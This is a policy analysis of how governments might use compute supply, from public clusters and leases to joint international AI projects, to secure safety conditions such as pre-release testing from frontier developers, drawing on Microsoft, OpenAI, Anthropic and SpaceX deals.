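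SoftBank obtained a major condition even though it doesn't run a cloud service. It reserved the right to cut its 2025 investment sharply if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. It had its own reasons to restructure, but SoftBank's condition gave it another reason to finish on time.

None of these companies had Microsoft's former share of supply, so the comparison can't rule out that dominance in compute has a strong effect of its own. Still, it fits the view that providing cash secures conditions more reliably than providing chips. The price of such conditions has also risen. Microsoft committed $13.0 billion to OpenAI in total and had paid $11.9 billion of it by June 2026. Amazon plans to invest nearly four times Microsoft's full commitment, and the known exclusivity it obtained is much narrower.

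Microsoft's shares in OpenAI had a mixed effect on its bargaining power. They gave it a reason to be consulted about OpenAI's restructuring, and a gain it would not have made by only renting out computing power. After the restructuring, OpenAI valued the stake at about $135 billion, more than eleven times what Microsoft had paid in. But the shares also made it harder for Microsoft to threaten OpenAI, because serious damage to the company would reduce the value of the stake. Microsoft's holding has since shrunk to about 24 per cent, according to appgefahren's *Microsoft*.

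### Commercial terms and safety terms

Almost all the terms that Microsoft is known to have obtained were commercial. The 2019 announcement promised that the new computing platform would "adhere to the two companies' shared principles on ethics and trust", but named no test that a model had to pass. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said the companies' teams regularly shared lessons about using AI safely. Neither announcement mentioned a right for Microsoft to delay a model because it was dangerous.

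Microsoft and OpenAI did set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. If he is right, the compute supplier broke a safety rule it had agreed with OpenAI.

Some conditions in the October 2025 agreement resemble those a government might want, but they had other purposes. OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would check any declaration that it had achieved AGI. A declaration would have affected Microsoft's revenue and rights, so Microsoft had good reason to want outside review. Six months later, the companies made the revenue share independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which removed much of the panel's original purpose. Even so, OpenAI had been willing to let outsiders judge its most important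 technical claim when enough money depended on the result.

The same agreement let OpenAI release the weights of some models, provided they met "requisite capability criteria", which the announcement doesn't explain. The wording suggests that Microsoft could previously restrict such releases, although OpenAI had published two open-weight models that August. A government could use a similar restriction to stop the release of dangerous models. For Microsoft, the restriction would also have protected the value of its licence, since customers who can download a good model for free have less reason to pay for one on Azure.

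OpenAI also imposed a condition on Microsoft. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would have to stay below compute thresholds. The agreement set these thresholds well above the size of the systems then used for leading models. OpenAI could limit its own supplier's use of compute because it had technology that Microsoft wanted.

### What a government in Microsoft's place could expect

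A government with Microsoft's share of supply could reasonably ask to examine models before their release. Microsoft obtained much more, including rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods and even to models meant only for internal use, although it competes with OpenAI for customers. A public testing body wouldn't use what it learned to sell a rival product, so if it could keep secrets, the K for this condition might be fairly low. But Microsoft was also funding OpenAI, so OpenAI's concession doesn't prove that it would have given officials access on the same terms.

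The right to delay a release would be harder to obtain. Microsoft earned money when OpenAI's products sold well, so the two companies usually wanted the same thing. A month's delay for outside testing would cost the developer money and bring it no new customers. There is no public example of OpenAI accepting or refusing a demand from Microsoft for such a delay, so the partnership provides almost no evidence about how much compute, if any, would be enough to secure that right.

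Keeping a dominant share would also be expensive. If three-quarters of the $24.1 billion Microsoft earned from OpenAI in a year paid for computing at $3 per accelerator-hour, it would have bought the equivalent of nearly 700,000 accelerators running all year, compared with 400,000 in the Centre's plan. Even with sales on this scale, Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier. A government that promised to supply most of one developer's compute would have to expand as fast as the developer wanted to, or let the developer buy elsewhere, as Microsoft did.

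Some of Microsoft's rights outlasted its dominance, which is more encouraging for a government. Its licence runs until 2032, and OpenAI must pay it a share of revenue until 2030, subject to the cap. While a developer still needed its help, a government could negotiate a long contract that required the developer to accept testing until a fixed date. The developer would probably try to renegotiate once it had other suppliers. Microsoft was often willing to give up a restriction for money, but a government would have to refuse such offers to keep its safety terms.

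A government would also lack some of Microsoft's other means of influence. Governments can become large customers for AI, but they don't sell software to companies worldwide as Microsoft does. They would struggle to hire 700 AI researchers at Silicon Valley salaries over a weekend to influence a boardroom dispute. They could buy shares, as Spain plans to do in its gigafactory, but those shares would have the same drawback as Microsoft's.

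Microsoft got its broadest exclusivity when OpenAI was small and short of capital. Today's leading developers can turn to Amazon, SoftBank and many other investors, so a government could obtain lasting conditions much more easily from laboratories that nobody yet considers important. Britain, for example, could require start-ups that receive its free compute to accept outside testing of any frontier model they build, even years later. Most of them will never build one, so the requirement would burden them little, and the government would benefit only if one of them became a leading developer.

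## Anthropic's suppliers: would a frontier developer rent from a government?

Anthropic rents most of the compute it uses, so it is a good test of whether a frontier developer would rent from a government. It buys from at least eight companies, and none has the exclusive position that Microsoft once had with OpenAI. Its contracts are also unusually visible, because its prospectus describes its largest commitments. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 after raising about $81.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

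### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Most of the table below comes from the prospectus, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a newer minimum for Google from an amended prospectus. The power figure for Amazon comes from Anthropic's April 2026 announcement, which agrees with Amazon's own. ITPro's *Reports* covers Nscale, a British start-up, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* covers two other young companies, Lambda and Fluidstack. The last two rows cover data centres Anthropic is commissioning for itself.

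| Supplier | What it supplies | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 chips | At least $110.0 billion; up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Broadcom | Leases on Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 |
| Google and other TPU providers | More TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 |
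| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion; 460 MW | Late 2027 into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion, most of it for about 350 MW in Texas | Into 2034 |
| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |
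| Fluidstack | Data centres in the United States | $50 billion | Announced in 2025 |
| OnePWR Solutions | Gas generators | $3.4 billion; 1.7 GW | Available within about two years |

The amounts mix minimums, ceilings and estimates, so adding them up gives only a rough total. In November Anthropic put its commitments at $900.9 billion and expected to spend about half of that by around 2030 (Hong, 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was still uncertain, because somebody had a right to cancel or a supplier had yet to secure financing, a site or regulatory approval.

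One of these contracts is almost exactly the size of the CERN for AI proposed by the Centre for Future Generations. Nscale would supply Anthropic with 460 MW, compared with 470 MW in the Centre's plan, for up to $7.4 billion a year. The Centre's cluster would need to earn about €7 billion a year to cover its costs, at €2.50 per GPU-hour and 80 per cent use. The comparison isn't exact, because Nscale's chips are newer and the two power figures may not count the same things. Still, a public facility built to the Centre's plan would offer Anthropic roughly what it has contracted to buy from Nscale, a company founded in 2024, at a similar price.

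The Centre's cluster would also supply only a small part of Anthropic's computing capacity. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) relays a count by The Information, an American technology publication, of the deals Anthropic signed in 11 months. They total 14.8 GW, more than 30 times the capacity of the Centre's cluster.

Anthropic depends more on Google as a chip designer than on any one company that rents it computing capacity. Google designs the chips that account for roughly half of the spending in the contracts Tom's Hardware lists, although Broadcom and others supply many of them. A government that rented out Nvidia GPUs would compete with at least four existing suppliers.

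### Renting from a rival

Both companies have confirmed the SpaceX lease. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced in May that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic took the entire site, and the lease soon grew to cover part of Colossus 2. By June it included about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). By October the two companies had agreed on about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. A year's rent at that rate would be about $37 billion, slightly more than the Centre's entire budget for three years.

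In February, Musk accused Anthropic's AI of hating several groups of people, which he called "misanthropic and evil". Three months later, Anthropic was renting computing from his company SpaceXAI, whose chatbot, Grok, competes with Anthropic's Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay $10 billion over six years for computing in Norway from Volta Infra Holdings, a company founded that January. A developer this willing to deal with rivals and newcomers would be unlikely to reject a government on principle.

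In a post on X that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Musk claimed for SpaceX a "right to reclaim the compute" if a tenant's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". If this right were in the contract, it would be the closest thing to a safety condition that any private supplier is known to have imposed on a frontier developer. But SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't mention it, neither Fortune (2026) nor Euronews (2026) could establish that the contract contains it, and Anthropic isn't known to have confirmed it. It is best to treat it as a statement by the supplier's chief executive rather than as a binding term.

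Musk may not need the right to reclaim the chips immediately. The leases' initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. SpaceX could then cancel because of something Claude did or because it wanted the chips for Grok. An immediate right to reclaim them would help in an emergency, when 90 days is too slow, but in ordinary bargaining the exit clause gives SpaceX most of the same leverage.

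The landlord's leverage comes from the cost of moving out. In June, when the rent was still $1.25 billion a month, PitchBook, a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. A landlord who threatened to give notice could therefore demand a concession worth almost that much before Anthropic would do better by leaving. The landlord has this leverage only after the tenant moves in, and it depends little on how the landlord's initial price compared with others.

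The threat also puts SpaceX's own revenue at risk. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or that SpaceX could use it itself. In November Musk said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). No one had reported a cancellation.

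Governments could copy the exit clause, but tenants would probably ask for something in return. Anthropic accepted the clause from SpaceX when it urgently needed chips. A developer with time to choose would want a long contract or lower rent, because a government's policy might change after an election.

A vague condition also leaves unclear who decides when the tenant has broken it. Willison assumed that Musk would decide personally what harms humanity, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk is also a competitor, and Euronews notes that regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States were investigating his chatbot over sexualised images. A government would be a more credible judge, but the tenant would still want to know in advance what could make it lose access to 300,000 GPUs. A named test with a time limit and an independent assessor would worry the tenant less,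 which would lower K (the cost of the condition).

In the other contracts, the known conditions are commercial. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the chips, and it can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem. Amazon, which Anthropic calls its primary training and cloud provider, is also an investor. It had put in $8 billion before April 2026, then added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. The cancellation terms that Tom's Hardware lists don't depend on what Anthropic's models can do or how Anthropic tests them, but the full contracts are confidential.

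### Why Anthropic rents

Anthropic rented from SpaceX mainly because SpaceX could supply capacity quickly. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers were running into usage limits. SpaceX could provide more than 300 MW within the month because it had already built Colossus 1 and moved its own training to Colossus 2. Anthropic used the new capacity to double the limits on its coding tool for most paying users.

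It paid heavily for that speed. The June price works out at about $5.30 per GPU-hour:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $5.27

That is nearly twice the €2.50, or roughly $2.90, that the Centre's cluster would need to break even, even though some of SpaceX's GPUs were older models. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic gave this spending as one of two main reasons for an operating loss of $567 million.

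Renting also ties up less of a developer's own money. Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors lent $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A separate company owns the equipment, Anthropic leases it, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt in case Anthropic defaults. The whole loan is nearly four times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, so buying the machines outright would have been very difficult.

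Governments usually borrow more cheaply than companies, so a public landlord could perhaps charge less than a private one without an explicit subsidy. But private lenders charge extra partly because the tenant may fail to pay. If taxpayers took on that risk without charging for it, they would be giving the developer a subsidy that didn't appear in any budget.

### Why it wants sites of its own

Anthropic's largest suppliers are also its rivals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a warning in the company's prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first, or learn enough about Anthropic's business to compete with it better. To depend on them less, Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, then build and run the facilities, while Anthropic leases the capacity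 and chooses the chips.

This lets Anthropic reserve a site early and order the chips once it knows what it needs, since a data centre takes longer to arrange than chips but costs less. Anthropic expects this to save money in the long term, and plans to replace expensive short-term compute as its own sites open. Its purchase of generators is part of the same effort. Hong reports that transformers, turbines and other electrical equipment can take years to obtain, and that the purchase is the largest direct investment an AI company has made in generating equipment.

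A dedicated site probably also appeals because the developer can control who gets near the machines that hold its model weights, which are a target for theft, and can have the building designed around its own chips. In a shared data centre, the landlord and the other tenants have a say in access and design.

Anthropic will still be a tenant under these arrangements, so "own" is a loose word for them. A government could be one of the partners, providing land, permits, a grid connection and a building while the developer brings the chips. In the Centre's budget, buildings, cooling and power equipment account for only about a quarter of the capital cost. If developers are short of power rather than chips, a government could get a good part of the leverage of a CERN for AI for about a quarter of the money. But it would need a site that was ready sooner than anyone else's, and Anthropic has just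 bought 1.7 GW of generators to avoid waiting for one.

### What a public landlord would have to match

A public facility would have to be ready when developers wanted it. SpaceX delivered within weeks, and even Nscale, which has to wait for a new campus, expects to start at the end of 2027. The EU's AI gigafactories are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. A public facility would also need the latest chips. The Centre's plan relies on GB200s, but Nscale will supply Vera Rubin, a newer Nvidia generation, and AMD's MI450 will arrive in 2027.

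A large training run also needs its capacity in one block. Colossus 1 provides more than 300 MW, while a large gigafactory could satisfy the EU's rules with 150 MW, and governments would control only part of that. Anthropic spent years developing software that spreads its work over different chips and suppliers, so it could probably use a smaller block of a few thousand public GPUs to serve customers or run experiments. But the same software makes it easier to leave a supplier, which reduces D (the value of capacity that a developer can't get elsewhere in time).

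A government landlord would also have to let Anthropic use the computers commercially. The first use Anthropic announced for Colossus 1 was serving its paying subscribers. Isambard-AI's rules would prohibit that, because they ban research for commercial gain and require results to be shared. The gigafactory rules are much less restrictive, but the supervising body must approve some agreements with non-EU companies, such as Anthropic, in advance. Anthropic would presumably accept a two-week review, but it might not accept one that could be reopened every year.

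Security could count for or against renting from a government. A government can draw on police and intelligence services that a start-up supplier doesn't have, but some developers might see those services as one of the risks. A public operator would probably have to agree not to let its staff inspect the model weights, and to run any safety tests through an interface that Anthropic controlled.

A determined government could do everything on this list, and an operator would earn a lot from it. Anthropic's contract with Volta is worth about $1.7 billion a year. A large gigafactory of the minimum final size would earn roughly €700 million, so a tenant on that scale could fill two of them. But the operators would then depend on Anthropic for nearly all their income.

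The offer would also come rather late. Reuters found that about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion in computing commitments was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic can't save that money by moving to a public facility. A government would compete for whatever Anthropic needs beyond its existing contracts and, from 2027, for the SpaceX lease.

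### Google as the opposite case

Google designs its own chips and builds its own data centres. In June 2026 it was planning to raise $80 billion for more AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It has enough capacity to sell Anthropic at least $121.3 billion worth. A public cluster would have almost nothing to offer Google. The discount would have to make up for leaving Google's own chips idle, and D would be close to zero.

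This matters even for conditions that bind only renters. If Anthropic held back a model for a month of testing, Google could release a competing one in that time, and some customers might switch. K is therefore higher for Anthropic than if every developer accepted the same delay. Anthropic might mind the test itself much less than being the only company that had to take it.

### How far a discount would go

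Suppose a public facility costs $12 billion a year, about the average annual budget in the Centre's plan. Anthropic rents a third of it for a year, at 20 per cent below a market price that just covers the facility's costs. It can get the same capacity elsewhere, so D is zero:

V = ⅓ × $12 billion × 20% = $0.8 billion

In return, the government wants Anthropic to hold back its next model for a month of outside testing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month.

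The delay would cost Anthropic the whole month's revenue only if all its customers stopped paying until the new model arrived. In practice most would keep using the existing models, so the loss that month would be much smaller. The discount would stop being worth it if Anthropic lost more than about 14 per cent of the month's revenue ($0.8 billion ÷ $5.65 billion).

So Anthropic wouldn't necessarily refuse. If the delay cost it 5 per cent of a month's revenue, or $0.28 billion, the discount would more than cover the loss. But Anthropic releases models often, including two in September 2026. If the condition applied to six releases a year, the same discount would cover a loss of only 2.4 per cent of a month's revenue on each. The discount would also be only about 1 per cent of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has to pay under its commitments in the 12 months after September 2026.

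### When there is nowhere else to go

Now suppose that Anthropic can't get this capacity anywhere else for a year. The third of the facility that it wants would cost $4 billion at the normal market price. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute, so as a rough guide the extra capacity would bring in $6.9 billion. Subtracting the $4 billion gives D:

D = $6.9 billion − $4 billion = $2.9 billion

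V = $0.8 billion + $2.9 billion = $3.7 billion

Refusing would now make sense for Anthropic only if the month of testing cost it at least about 65 per cent of a month's revenue. A loss that large is hard to imagine while its older models are still on sale, so the government could expect Anthropic to accept even without the discount.

SpaceX's price gives a second estimate of D. If Anthropic had to pay $5.30 per GPU-hour for what normally costs $2.90, the $4 billion of compute would cost about $3.3 billion more. This is close to the first estimate, though partly by luck, since the first depends on an average return and the second on a comparison of different chips. D could be much higher if Anthropic used all the new capacity to serve customers it was turning away. Only about 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, and the rest earned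 nothing directly.

A shortage probably lowers K as well. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than its compute could meet, so an older model could keep the same chips busy and earning money during the month of testing, though perhaps at a lower price. The condition would therefore cost the developer least when the government's compute is most valuable to it.

A year's wait is plausible, because Anthropic normally buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In spring 2026 it needed much more capacity immediately. A government with 220,000 GPUs to spare could have charged a little over half of SpaceX's price, covered its costs, and asked for outside testing. SpaceX had that bargaining position and seems to have used it mostly to charge a higher rent.

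The difficulty is having the GPUs to spare. Keeping a third of the facility empty in case of a shortage would cost the government up to $4 billion a year in lost rent. It would be cheaper to let researchers use those GPUs on the condition that the government could take them back at short notice. Isambard-AI's rules already allow it to pause projects for urgent national needs, though researchers might object to counting a commercial developer's chip shortage as one.

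The testing condition would also have to remain in force after the shortage ends. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to give up the SpaceX lease first, because it is expensive and the easiest to leave. If a government had used the same shortage to impose testing, Anthropic would give up that lease next, unless the contract required it to keep submitting its models after it left. Nscale and AMD are due to have started deliveries by the end of 2027, so if the first gigafactory opens in late 2028, it will need a new shortage to impose testing.

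## Joint projects that would exclude private rivals

Anthropic could leave a public facility as soon as other suppliers had spare chips. Some proposals would prevent this by making a joint public project the only place where anyone could train the most advanced models, much as CERN is the only place that produces the highest-energy collisions. A developer would then have to accept the project's terms or give up work at the frontier.

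### Who would join and who would pay

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the strictest version. One highly secure site, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, would host all the world's research on advanced AI. Member states would outlaw training runs elsewhere that exceeded a set number of arithmetic operations, and would require cloud companies to block them. They would also deny AI chips, and the designs and equipment for making them, to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Private companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

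Belfield predicts that a single cluster will eventually cost $100 billion or more, and he wants the United States and its allies to share the expense. *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's record of a $15,000 grant for his research, describes an early version of the proposal as a CERN for AI that would bring frontier training runs together in one facility. He now compares the project to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and a lead contractor, Lockheed Martin. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a pilot cluster in the United States and expand only if the pilot went well. The American government would probably make the decisions. Allies and companies could object or withdraw, but would have no formal vote.

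In a later phase of Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively. The partnership would use the chips for training, then pass them on to licensed companies. The proposal wouldn't ban private training, and a developer that stayed outside the partnership could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models.

A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would stop other countries from offering developers a refuge. Belfield models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met an international agency's standards for regulating frontier AI. They would start with a register of chips, which could rely on reports from just six companies, and later add random audits and chips with built-in location verification. Belfield thinks the threat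 of losing access would be effective because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, so a country that was cut off would soon fall behind.

A more recent plan, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by the research organisation Forethought, combines a legal ban with shares that members buy. Forethought takes the structure from Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network. It presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

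*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little compute or money to compete alone, pool their chips, researchers and data. The paper has 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and CAIRNE's Holger Hoos. Their plan leaves out the United States and doesn't propose any limit on private training.

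| Plan | Members | Funding | Role of companies | What stops a developer training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states; the US and China might lead | Member states; no published budget | Cloud companies enforce the limit; narrow AI stays private | A legal ban above a compute threshold, plus chip export controls |
| Allied partnership | US, with allies in Europe and East Asia, Canada and Australia | Governments, companies and investors; eventually hundreds of billions of dollars | Partners and contractors that can profit | Chipmakers sell the best chips first, or only, to the partnership |
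| Intelsat for AGI | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany at first | Members and outside investors buy shares | One or more develop the models under contract | Members ban large training runs that the project hasn't approved |
| Blueprint | Bridge powers, without the US or China | Members' money, compute and data; tens of billions of dollars | They build products on the partnership's models and may supply data | Nothing |

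### What exclusivity does to the bargain

In the leverage test, D is normally the value of capacity that a developer can't find elsewhere in time. Under exclusivity it becomes the value of staying at the frontier at all. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, of which roughly $28 billion was left after it had paid for compute. Suppose it would lose half of that if it could no longer train frontier models:

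D = ½ × $28 billion = $14 billion a year

Even if Anthropic lost $0.28 billion to outside testing on each of six releases a year, as in the earlier example, D would cover the losses about eight times over. K would probably be lower as well, because Google would face the same delay.

A facility with no rivals can therefore set any terms its users will tolerate. A developer would leave frontier work or try to move abroad if the terms outweighed the benefits of staying. The leading developers could also refuse the terms together, in which case none would fall behind the others. Forethought's plan guards against this because companies would compete for the development contract, and each would fear losing it to a rival.

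Belfield's partnership would find it harder to impose terms, because he wants the companies to join willingly. He thinks nationalising them would cost trillions of dollars or lead to long lawsuits. The partnership would also get its exclusive supply of chips only after the pilot cluster had succeeded, so the companies would negotiate their terms of entry while they could still buy chips themselves.

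A government that built an enormous cluster wouldn't stop private developers from using their own. To exclude them, it would have to forbid training outside its cluster or control who gets the chips. Most of that power lies with the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute and the leading chip designers. The rest lies with a few countries in the supply chain, especially Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines that TSMC can't replace. Japan and South Korea also supply essential parts of the chain. The EU has about 5 per cent of the compute, so developers could avoid an EU-only ban by training in other places.

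With a ban in force, the public facility could be small. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run. Switzerland's Apertus used more than six times that, so it would have been illegal outside MAGIC. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which was already on sale when Hausenloy and colleagues wrote, used 20 times the limit. At the rate Apertus trained, Isambard-AI could pass 10²⁴ operations in little more than a week, which no private company could lawfully do, however many chips it had.

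Forethought suggests a limit of 10²⁷ operations, which is much closer to current practice. The cluster in the Centre for Future Generations' plan could perform that many in roughly six weeks. A project would need a cluster of about that size to do useful work above the limit, but its leverage over developers would come from the ban.

### What the facility adds to a ban

A government that could close every other training site could instead license them. Belfield separately recommends a similar policy, under which a company could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepted government oversight. That would impose outside testing without a joint facility, so the facility's proponents need to explain why it is needed.

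One reason for creating the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is to provide a place where research could legally continue. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because its abilities may grow quickly during training, so they want constant supervision and the means to stop a run. MAGIC would first try to match existing models with designs that it could prove safe, and would move on to more capable ones only if that worked. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, adds that a worldwide limit on compute would let the consortium do this research without racing anyone.

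Inspectors at licensed private sites could do much of the same supervision, but one site is easier to watch than twenty, and a private developer has little reason to spend years on a safer design that performs worse. A ban without such research might also never end, since nobody would learn how to build the forbidden systems safely.

The other part concerns states rather than developers. MAGIC would share scientific results, such as new medicines, among all its members. In Forethought's plan, even non-members would benefit if they agreed not to train frontier models. They would receive part of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. States that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

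A licensing system would offer these countries much less, because the profits would stay with American companies and the decisions with the American government. The Netherlands and Japan might then see little reason to keep restricting their own exports. Most of these countries have no frontier developer, so they would give up little by signing a ban, and a joint project would give them a share and a vote in return for enforcing it. This seems the best argument for building the facility, which would help hold the coalition together, although the developers would obey because of the ban.

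### How long a monopoly lasts

Intelsat is an example of governments using a joint project to change what a dominant company would have built. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, planned its own satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American government objected because AT&T was working on satellites that needed expensive ground stations and had little commercial reason to serve developing countries, whose goodwill the government wanted in the Cold War.

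In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, and told it to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone companies received half of its shares. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. The United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, but the most important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, and so required some European support. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above a fixed point on the Earth and can work with cheaper ground stations.

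The governments got a technical condition that AT&T probably wouldn't have chosen. They got it because of legislation and because Washington controlled the rockets that any American network would have needed. European governments had considered a rival system but found they lacked the technology, and the founding agreements ruled out regional networks.

Intelsat kept its near-monopoly on international satellite communications for a little over a decade. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic and regional satellites then took some of its business, and fibre-optic cables took most of the telephone calls between fixed points. Its members privatised it in 2001.

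Better algorithms could weaken an AI monopoly, as cables weakened Intelsat's, by letting developers get the same result with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the legal limit over time. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, a limit of 10²⁴ operations from October 2023 would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10²² by October 2026. Training BLOOM in 2022 took nearly nine times that many operations, on 384 GPUs. Authorities would then have to police ordinary university machines as well as a few giant data centres, which is much harder to do and to justify.

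Belfield's chip controls have the same weakness, but they affect few other users for now because the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

### A coalition without the United States

The middle-power version has neither a ban nor control of the chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is American, 15 per cent is Chinese and 5 per cent is in the EU. A developer that rejected the coalition's terms would therefore lose access to only a small part of the world's supply.

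An October 2025 count of known clusters found the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in the G7 countries outside the United States, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The count must be incomplete or out of date, because Colossus 2 alone now has about 550,000 accelerators, but the gap is very large on any count.

Abecassis and colleagues expected new sites to help, including five EU gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU now plans smaller sites that will probably open later. The cost of the leading cluster has also grown faster than they projected. They expected it to be $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, but warned that such estimates were unreliable. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would already cost nearly $38 billion.

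The notes to the Blueprint describe a more serious problem: the partnership would depend on the United States continuing to sell it GPUs. The US government could refuse or attach its own conditions, so the partnership might have to accept a supplier's terms rather than set terms for developers.

If it includes the right countries, the coalition has more to withhold than to offer. Forethought says that if the United States tried to develop AGI alone, allies could threaten to stop supplying chips or chipmaking machines, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Belfield makes a similar point about Dutch and East Asian suppliers, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. He still considers a project without the United States a poor second choice, partly because Japan, South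 Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection against China.

An export ban would also take time to hurt developers, who would keep the chips they already had, while ASML and TSMC would lose sales immediately. The pressure would fall mainly on the US government. The Dutch government might threaten to block ASML's exports to gain a vote in an American project or a change in American law, but it would have trouble using the same threat to make a particular company delay a model.

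Middle powers can seek leverage without a shared data centre. Chatham House suggests that they gain it by becoming indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. Forethought recommends that they build factories, robots and semiconductors. It doesn't recommend frontier AI development, because catching up with the United States looks so difficult. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that these countries commit to buying from one another, which would give their companies anchor customers. They could do so within Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, when their interests match Washington's, and alongside it when they need to be independent.

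Abecassis and colleagues can reasonably reply that their main aim is independence. A government with no good model of its own has to accept whatever OpenAI or Anthropic offers, or go without. A public model would give the government a better alternative, so it could demand better terms as a customer. The model would have to be good enough for ministries and companies to use, but not the best in the world. Free open models might serve the same purpose for less money. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that these will remain available, since they expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing the most capable ones.

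### Objections to a single project

A project with a strong hold over developers would have few rivals able to check its power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved quickly enough. In an earlier paper on merging Western efforts, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought found it very unclear whether a merger would be good overall, but guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

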